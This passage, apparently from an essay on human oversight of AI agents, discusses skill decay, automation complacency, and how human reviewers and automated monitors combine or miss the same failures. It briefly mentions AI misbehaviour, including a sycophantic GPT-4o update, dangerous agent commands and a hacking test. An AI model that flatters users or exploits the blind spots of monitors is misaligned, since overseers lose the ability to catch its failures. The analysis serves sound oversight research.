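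Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a detected failure, because the user may prefer another approach. But users know what they want the program to do, so they have something to compare the plan with. They may see a hundred commands in a day, and a single one in the middle of a long task may mean little to them.

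### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may no longer be approving each action because they have found a better way to oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

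Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a drop in individual approvals is a poor measure of oversight, and requiring people to approve every action could add work without making anyone safer.

The increase in interruptions has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, because those who dislike working with an agent will have given up before then.

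Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than noticing a failure. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they stop Claude to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns contained a mistake they should have stopped but didn't.

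These figures can be consistent with the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that experience with agents didn't help people fix silent defects. Experienced users may have learned to recognise when an agent is stuck or has misunderstood the request, both of which are visible while it works. But a program that ignores refunds looks the same as a working one until someone tests a refund.

Watching everything an agent does is becoming impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools that show them what the agents are doing, so what they notice will increasingly depend on what those tools display.

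## How automation erodes the skill to notice failures

Mackworth studied temporary lapses. Over months or years, automation can also erode the ability to notice failures, so that even a rested, attentive overseer doesn't recognise one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how this could happen in plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it.

### Left with the hard cases

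Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, mostly checking that the computer is working and taking over when it isn't. Taking over is harder than the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

Suppose a reviewer of an AI service's answers sees 100 failures a year. The company then installs a monitor that catches 95 of them before the reviewer sees them. The reviewer has five left to learn from, and these will mostly be difficult ones, because the monitor catches the easy ones. If the monitor breaks down, the reviewer has to catch all the kinds of failure they have hardly seen since it was installed.

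A loss of manual skill can also make a fault harder to notice. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a target level in a few steps, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a beginner. When a reading then looks wrong, the operator has to work out whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy adjustment.

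Operators also can't follow a computer's decisions as it makes them if it takes account of more measurements than a person can, and does so faster. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because the company automated the decisions in the belief that human judgement wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The paper bases its argument on examples and earlier research on operators, and doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost.

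### Four ways to lose the skill

People can lose a skill simply by not using it. They find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need, and Bainbridge compares the operator's knowledge to a school subject someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Most research on skill decay measures the effects of disuse.

Overseers who keep practising can also get worse if they stop finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge points out that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. If software corrects an error before it has any visible effect, a reviewer who missed the error never finds out.

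Operators who rely on automation also lose track of what the system has been doing lately. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the screen by an alarm starts without that feel. This knowledge fades within hours, but an operator can rebuild it fairly quickly by watching the process.

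Automation can hide the signs an operator needs, because a controller that keeps correcting a drift also keeps the reading steady until the drift is too large to correct. A nurse who turns up a patient's oxygen knows that the steady reading is misleading, but when a machine makes the adjustment, there may be nobody who knows this.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. Concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills, dates back to at least 1983. Suppose a team has 20 veterans who each recognise 70% of failures. Every year two of them retire and are replaced by two newcomers who each recognise 40%. After five years the team's average has fallen to 55%, although nobody has forgotten anything and yearly tests would show no decline in any individual.

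### How fast skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), combined the results of 53 articles in which people learned something, stopped practising and took a test later. The researchers measured the loss as an effect size, d, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation. (This isn't the d′ of signal detection theory.) A d of −1 means that the average person after the break performed about as well as someone at the 16th percentile just after training.

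| Time without practice | Average change (d) | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | 3 |

The paper's abstract gives the loss after more than a year as −1.4, slightly larger than in its detailed results. Its discussion describes the average person as performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, but that figure mistakenly treats a percentile as a share of performance. A loss of −1.4 would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of newly trained people.

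Arthur and colleagues conclude that longer breaks cause greater losses, and report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the break and the change in performance across the eight groups. Without the first row, the correlation falls to −0.07, so these figures show a large loss within a week and no clear trend afterwards. People probably do forget more over time, but the studies of long and short breaks tested different tasks, which could hide the trend. More than half of the data points come from breaks of a week or less.

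Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found no clear linear relationship between the length of a break from practice and the loss of skill. The average loss across its 111 effects was much smaller, at −0.38. The two reviews differ too much to establish how often an overseer needs to practise.

The kind of task made more difference. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. The average loss was 1.00 when the test measured accuracy and 0.32 when it measured speed. Noticing failures is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so both results are discouraging for overseers. They aren't independent, though, because the cognitive tasks in the review were also more likely to be tested for accuracy.

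None of these figures measures the ability to notice failures. Arthur and colleagues left the learning of perceptual skills for another review, and 88% of their data came from laboratories. Their participants also stopped practising completely, whereas overseers keep watching the automated system. Watching may preserve some of the skill, but researchers can find out only by testing people who have spent years overseeing such systems.

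### Airline pilots without their alerts

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew alongside a copilot who carried out instructions but didn't point out problems.

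The pilots' hand-flying had held up well, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. When they flew an arrival without either, they left the assigned course in one of 48 cases and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in five. With the autopilot on, they never left the course and strayed that far from the altitude once.

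The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the route. All had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Seven misidentified the point for abandoning the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots remembered how to work the older equipment, but some lost track of where they were and what came next.

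The researchers also secretly switched off the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. Unlike most research on skill decay, this part of the study tested whether people could notice a failure when the automated monitor gave no warning.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
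| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots commented on 47 of the 48 faults. But many didn't check the other instruments, and all five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they solved the airspeed problem.

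But the pilots may not have noticed the faults early. Casner and colleagues report how many pilots spoke up but not how long it took them. Three-quarters followed the faulty altimeter far enough to set off a separate altitude alarm, and all but one followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. Some may have realised something was wrong only when those alarms sounded. Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble, so they may notice more than they would on an ordinary flight.

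The study can't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because nobody had tested these pilots before they started using it and there was no comparison group of pilots who flew mostly by hand. The most suggestive evidence comes from asking the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who more often thought about something other than the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the researchers measured the wandering thoughts and the errors in the same sessions, so for some pilots a bad day may explain both.

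### Does noticing fade before doing?

People are likely to lose the ability to notice failures before they lose the ability to act on them, partly because actions produce feedback. A pilot who steers badly sees the aircraft drift, but an overseer who misses a failure sees nothing unusual. Physical skills are also hard to forget once people have practised them enough to perform them with little thought. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft had changed little, but their mental skills, which include recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

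An overseer's expectations also go out of date, because an AI service may behave differently after every update, unlike aircraft controls, which work the same way for decades. An overseer who hasn't read the service's answers for six months may misjudge what is normal now, even with a perfect memory of how it used to behave. Recent practice likewise mattered more than years of experience when people judged mammograms at a glance.

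The evidence that noticing fades first is weak. The 747 pilots remarked on nearly every fault and did worse at checking and diagnosing. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost slightly less on tests of recognition (−0.85) than on tests of recall (−0.96), and noticing a failure is arguably closer to recognition. Whether noticing fades first probably depends on how obvious the failure is. Any pilot may always be able to notice an airspeed that makes no sense, but only someone who has recently read many normal chatbot replies will notice a slightly odd one.

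### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI erodes people's ability to detect things comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who finds an adenoma that the software didn't mark has caught its mistake, although finding an adenoma isn't the same as finding a fault in the software.

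Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

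The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

These percentages are shares of all patients examined, because nobody knows how many had adenomas. If 40% of patients in both periods had them, the doctors' hit rate, meaning the share of those patients in whom they found an adenoma, fell from 71% to 56%. But if the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to 31.5%, the hit rate didn't change. The study was observational, and the patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations nearly doubled. For more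 than a third of patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This makes it more plausible that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. It is also possible, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

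The fall varied widely between centres, from 12.1 points at the centre with the highest initial rate and 8.4 at the next highest to 3.8 and 0.8 at the other two. As the researchers acknowledge, unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even if nothing has changed. The fall was 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could be due to chance, and 15.1 points among the five women. With so few doctors, this is probably weak evidence about men and women in general, but it shows that the average depends heavily on a handful of people. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

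Even if the fall is real, disuse is an unlikely explanation. In the second period the doctors did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, 82% as many as before, and another 734 with it. They may have lost some practice when the screening programme stopped, but that had nothing to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment with mammograms in which physicians detected less when they expected help from AI. If that is what happened in Poland, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped using it fully, and a reminder might have been enough to make them use it again. Records of how long the doctors spent looking might have settled the question, but the researchers had none.

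Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, calling the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on software to spot growths may put more effort into bringing the whole surface of the bowel into view and deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still work without the software. Replying to these and other critics, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

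### Unaided detection that did not fall

A larger study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no loss of skill. It followed one centre for three years after it put detection software in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients whose doctors used the software with 2,356 similar patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the centre installed the software maintained a higher detection rate in examinations without it. Those who had found fewer showed no significant change.

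The doctors worked in rooms with and without the software, so some may have learned from what it marked and used that knowledge when working without it. *Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility but adds that the study can't separate such learning from other influences. The reply also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues that found that using the software in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

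Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss important ones. Okumura and colleagues think the groups probably differed in some unmeasured way, because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and a doctor would hardly need help to see them. Okumura's explanation seems more likely, since even a distracted doctor would hardly miss a cancer that size. But if Henry and East are right, a detection rate can stay level while people stop noticing the most important things.

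The Japanese study is larger and lasted longer than the Polish one, but neither was a randomised test of how exposure to AI affects unaided skill. Together they give little reason to think experienced doctors inevitably lose the ability to detect adenomas when they use AI part of the time, but they can't show what would happen to doctors who used it for every patient for ten years.

### Programmers who are still learning

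Beginners, unlike experienced doctors, may fail to develop a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers knew the programming language Python but did not know the library (a collection of ready-made code) they had to use for two short tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without it.

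Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, which asked participants to find what was wrong with a piece of code. Those questions come close to measuring the skill an overseer of a coding agent needs. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had practised what the questions tested.

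How participants used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written did far better on the quiz than those who left the work to it. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable people who would have done well anyway.

The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would close with more experience or whether established programmers forget how to debug. Its result fits the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that experience with coding agents didn't clearly help people find silent defects, since people who let an agent fix every error get little practice at recognising errors.

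### An accounting firm that lost its software

People may not realise that they have lost a skill until they need it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had long relied on software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm withdrew the software, it found that its accountants no longer knew how to do the work themselves.

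The researchers describe a vicious circle in which reliance on the software made both the staff and the firm complacent. Accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Each change made them more dependent on the software, and neither they nor their managers recognised the loss of skill. This case study covers one firm and is based largely on what people told the researchers, who didn't test how many faulty results the accountants would have caught before and after. It plausibly explains how a firm can lose the ability to notice errors without anyone reporting a problem.

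Surveys are therefore an unreliable guide to how much skill people have lost. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Some of these respondents may be worrying needlessly, and the accountants apparently worried too little about losing their own skills.

Some lost skills may be unnecessary. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Similarly, an overseer no longer needs to recognise a failure that a monitor reliably catches. But surgeons can see when a complication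 occurs and then decide whether they need an older technique, while an overseer who has lost the skill to notice a silent failure can't know that the skill is needed.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have worked with automated predictions for longer than most professions. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of a "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters would stop practising meteorology and just pass on the computer's predictions.

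Decades later, American forecasters were still improving on computer forecasts. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared the forecasts of the centre's staff with those of the models available to them. Over two decades, the forecasters' next-day predictions of heavy rain (at least an inch in 24 hours) were 20% to 40% better than those of two American models and 5% to 15% better than those of the leading European model. When forecasters changed an automated temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they generally made it much more accurate.

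That last result comes close to measuring how well forecasters notice failures, because they have to suspect that the automated figure is badly wrong before changing it by that much. It doesn't show that they kept all their old skills, since they might have been good at correcting a model but much worse than their predecessors at forecasting without one. They also failed to beat the best automated forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected for known biases.

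Forecasters had advantages that many overseers lack. They changed the automated forecast as part of their daily work, which kept them in practice, and they followed the weather closely enough to know what was normal. They could also check each change against the next day's weather, whereas a doctor who overlooks an adenoma may not find out for years, if ever.

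## Combining human suspicion with automated alarms

A second detector is useful only if it catches failures that the first one misses. A person who catches 40% of failures could add a lot or almost nothing to a monitor that catches 70%, depending on whether the two tend to miss the same failures.

### When a second detector helps

If the person is equally likely to miss a failure whether or not the monitor catches it, the misses are independent, and the share of failures that both miss is the product of their miss rates. For example, if the person misses 60% of failures and the monitor misses 30%, 18% of failures get past both.

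Usually some failures are hard for everyone, so the misses are correlated. The correlation ρ between two yes-or-no outcomes is the amount by which the joint share exceeds ab, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

Here the square root is about 0.224, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.112 to the 0.18 expected if the misses were independent. The person and the monitor together then miss about 29% of failures. The monitor alone misses 30%, so adding the person raises the share of failures caught by less than one percentage point.

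With these miss rates, the correlation between the person's misses and the monitor's can't exceed about 0.53, the point at which the person catches nothing that the monitor misses. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum. The share of the monitor's misses that the person catches is easier to interpret. It is 40% if the misses are independent and under 3% if they correlate at 0.5.

Even a small correlation between human and monitor misses can reduce how many failures humans catch after the monitor has missed them. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the correlation was about 0.09, but the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the monitor had allowed, less than half of what they would have caught if the misses had been independent.

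### What the second detector costs

A second detector also adds false alarms. Suppose 10,000 agent runs include 100 failures, the person wrongly flags 5% of normal runs, and the monitor wrongly flags 1%. The table assumes that the two detectors' false alarms are independent.

| Who has to flag a run | Failures caught (of 100) | Normal runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
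| The person | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| The monitor | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Either one, independent misses | 82 | 589 | 12% |
| Either one, misses correlated at 0.5 | 71 | 589 | 11% |
| Both, independent misses | 28 | 5 | 85% |
| Both, misses correlated at 0.5 | 39 | 5 | 89% |

If a flag from either the person or the monitor is enough to raise an alarm, and their misses are independent, adding the person catches 12 more failures and raises 490 more false alarms, or about 41 false alarms for each extra failure caught. If their misses correlate at 0.5, the person catches roughly one more failure for the same 490 false alarms.

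Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse both rules. Requiring both the person and the monitor to flag a failure may give more correct decisions than the person alone when failures are rare, because it removes false alarms. Accepting a flag from either may give more correct decisions than the monitor alone when failures are common. This comparison treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. An organisation that considers a missed data leak worse than a false alarm might reasonably accept either flag even when leaks are rare.

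An organisation could also catch more failures by lowering the monitor's alarm threshold. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, a monitor with the same d′ and 589 false alarms would catch about 90 failures by itself, compared with 82 when it is combined with an independent person. Nobody would have to read 10,000 runs.

The calculation assumes that every failure gives the monitor some evidence. A program that counts failed requests gets no evidence of an invented order number, so it would miss that failure at any threshold. A person is worth adding for failures like these.

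The monitor's best setting also depends on who checks its alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an automated monitor that alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. It treats the two as noisy channels with partly correlated errors. Sorkin and Woods found that the best threshold for the pair differs from the one that gives the monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms by itself, which designers usually choose. They recommend taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold.

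The same example shows why. The monitor in the table raises 169 flags. If the reviewer has time to check only 50 and picks them at random, they will include about 21 real failures. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags one normal run in 1,000 would produce about 50 flags, of which about 40 would be real. The monitor itself would catch fewer failures, but the reviewer would see nearly twice as many. (A monitor that ranks its flags by severity would avoid much of this problem.)

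### Experiments on people working with AI

On average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that the combinations fell short of the better partner by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), though they beat people alone by 0.64.

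*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations of a person and an AI gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. People who know less than the system will sometimes overrule it when it is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was going away.

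Newer evidence suggests it hasn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

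The loss is probably a little exaggerated. It is measured against whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and when two partners are about equally good, the higher score is often partly due to luck. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. But correcting either problem seems unlikely to turn a loss of this size into a gain.

These averages don't show that adding a human overseer to a monitor makes detection worse. In many of the experiments, the person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision, so they can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the person and the monitor can each raise an alarm and neither can cancel the other's, together they catch at least as many failures as the monitor alone. The experiments are more relevant where staff can dismiss an alarm, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in June 2026 when they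 let the hacking test continue.

Suppose a person makes the final decision and never changes a judgement that they and the monitor agree on. Under Campagner and colleagues' definitions, the final decisions are more accurate than the monitor's only if the person correctly overrules the monitor more often than they wrongly overrule it. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger algorithm can discourage people from correcting it. The combination could still outperform both the person and the algorithm despite automation bias, as long as their errors were different enough.

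The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made systematically different errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain it. It is consistent with the arithmetic, though, since a person who looks for the same failures in the same transcripts as the monitor will probably miss many of the same ones. An organisation can make the misses less correlated by giving the person different sources of information, such as customers, or by hiding the monitor's verdict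 until the person has recorded their own.

### Accepting unease as a reason to escalate

Some hospitals let nurses call the rapid response team solely because they are worried about a patient. An AI company could similarly let any reviewer escalate a suspicion to someone who can investigate it, without having to name a fault. This would suit reviewers who sense a problem they can't explain, since people who have to give a reason may keep quiet or make one up.

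The evidence for combining human suspicion with automated alarms is mostly indirect. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic were usually right when they suspected that a patient was deteriorating, but most of their calls didn't bring a clinician to the bedside. Letting people raise an alarm is therefore not enough unless somebody has a duty to respond. A company could, for example, require someone to investigate each reported suspicion within a day, which would be a milder version of OpenAI's rule for severe monitor alerts.

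Gaube and colleagues point out that acting on a suspicion also has to be feasible, and this depends partly on how long it takes. If one suspicion in 20 is real and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one, finding a real failure takes ten hours on average. That is little time to spend on a fault that affects millions of users, but a lot for a misspelt heading.

Nobody seems to have published the hit rate or false-alarm rate of a scheme that combines human overseers' suspicions about AI systems with automated alarms. A company could start collecting the data with a ten-second form that records the time, the output and how worried the person is. Engineers would later add whether they found a fault. The form would capture when the person first noticed something, which incident records usually lack, and would also capture hunches that led nowhere.

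### Letting testers block a launch

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models before release. The hands-on testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written standards for model behavior. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt off.

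It is hard to tell whether testers now have more power. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model, but collecting feedback doesn't give anyone the power to block a release. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly described a launch that it stopped on testers' unease alone. It may have done so privately, since a company has little reason to publicise a product it didn't release.

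A veto also needs a rule for how many testers must object. Suppose ten testers judge an update independently, and each has a 40% chance of feeling uneasy if the update is faulty and a 10% chance if it is harmless.

| Testers needed to block | Faulty updates blocked | Harmless updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 83% | 7% |

If one tester could block a launch, the company would hold back most of its harmless updates and would probably soon ignore the testers. Requiring three objections gives a much better balance, but it works only if testers write down their opinions before they talk to each other. Otherwise, one confident colleague could persuade the rest. The company would also need to record testers' unease about updates that turned out well, to find out the real percentages.

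### Software that watches the experts

People don't have to report a suspicion if software can infer it from what they do. The best-tested example is CONCERN, which tracks how closely nurses are watching a patient. Fewer patients died in the units that used it. A similar program for AI services might track how often experienced users interrupt an agent, rewrite its output or ask the same question again.

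Like CONCERN, such a program would mostly relay to other people what the experts had already noticed. It would therefore tend to miss the same failures the experts miss, but it could still help if reports often go unanswered.

AI companies already record some of the necessary behaviour, such as how often people interrupt Claude Code. Interruptions would be difficult to use as an alarm, since many have nothing to do with a failure. Automation complacency could also be mistaken for a sign that an agent is working well, because an expert who has stopped checking the agent will rarely interrupt it. And employees who know that software monitors them for signs of worry may behave differently.

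### Reading what the monitor passed

Someone who reads only flagged transcripts can find the monitor's false alarms but never its misses. To find misses, a person has to read a sample of the transcripts the monitor passed as normal.

In the earlier example, the monitor passes 9,831 runs, including 30 failures. A reviewer who reads 500 of them at random will see one or two failures on average and recognise fewer than one. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that few exist. If a perfect reviewer reads 300 random runs and finds none, up to 1% of runs could still be failures, at 95% confidence. For a reviewer who recognises only 40% of failures, the limit is 2.5%, or about 250 of the 9,831 runs. The low-prevalence effect could lower the reviewer's hit rate further.

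Reviewers can improve their chances of finding failures by reading more transcripts where they suspect problems, such as those from new kinds of task or from users who complained. They should also read a smaller random sample, because a targeted sample can't show how common failures are overall and leaves out failures in places nobody suspected.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed four groups of three specialists in psychology or computer science, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left them less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes they expected the AI to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

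Some participants also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This might keep an overseer motivated, but a person probably adds least on easy cases. Participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. The workshops did not test whether meeting these needs helps overseers find more errors.

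### Planted failures

Because real weapons are rare, airports use software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards shows the screener a message that it wasn't real. Screeners see threats more often, and their employer can measure how many they miss.

Some experimental evidence supports mixing in short periods of frequent targets. Wolfe and colleagues, who had demonstrated the low-prevalence effect, later found that brief retraining with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable criterion when targets became rare again. However, a less strict criterion also brings more false alarms.

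A company could plant failures without much extra work. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts a week, one in every 1,000 transcripts contains a real failure, and the company adds five transcripts with planted failures. At five minutes each, the added transcripts take 25 minutes to read, and someone also has to write them. The reviewer now sees about five failures a week instead of one every ten weeks. After 20 weeks, the company has results from 100 planted failures and can estimate how often the reviewer catches that kind of failure to within about ten percentage points.

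Researchers have planted failures to measure how well people oversee AI, both in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands and in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants in the second study improved after seeing some of their results, but the study had no comparison group without feedback. Neither experiment tested whether planting failures regularly keeps overseers alert for months.

Planted failures are limited to what somebody can think of, so they mostly give overseers practice on the kinds of failure that a programmer could also set a monitor to detect. Overseers may also learn to recognise signs that a failure was planted rather than signs of real failure, especially if one person writes all the planted ones.

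### Unaided work, simulators and feedback

Scheduled work without the monitor would keep overseers in practice at spotting the failures it normally catches. The Japanese colonoscopy study offers some support, since doctors who worked both with and without detection software maintained their unaided detection rate. The 747 pilots' results suggest that mental skills, such as keeping track of a route, need the practice more than physical ones.

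Switching a monitor off is risky, but a company can get much of the same benefit by hiding the monitor's results from a reviewer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. If a reviewer worked this way on a tenth of the 10,000 runs in the earlier example, about ten of those 1,000 runs would contain failures. The reviewer would catch about four of them and the monitor about seven. With the monitor off, the company would lose those seven catches and have only the reviewer's four. Hiding the monitor's results only delays its alarms briefly, and the most urgent ones should still go through immediately.

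This arrangement would also show whether the person and the monitor miss the same failures. Planting failures would reveal the ones that both miss, which otherwise can't be counted. There don't seem to be any published results from such a scheme with AI overseers.

Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Bainbridge argued that training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. A company could show overseers of AI agents the transcript of a past incident one step at a time and ask when they would raise an alarm. Comparing that moment with the monitor's alarm on the same transcript would show which came first and by how much. The company would also need to include normal transcripts to measure false alarms, and to replace the material as its models changed.

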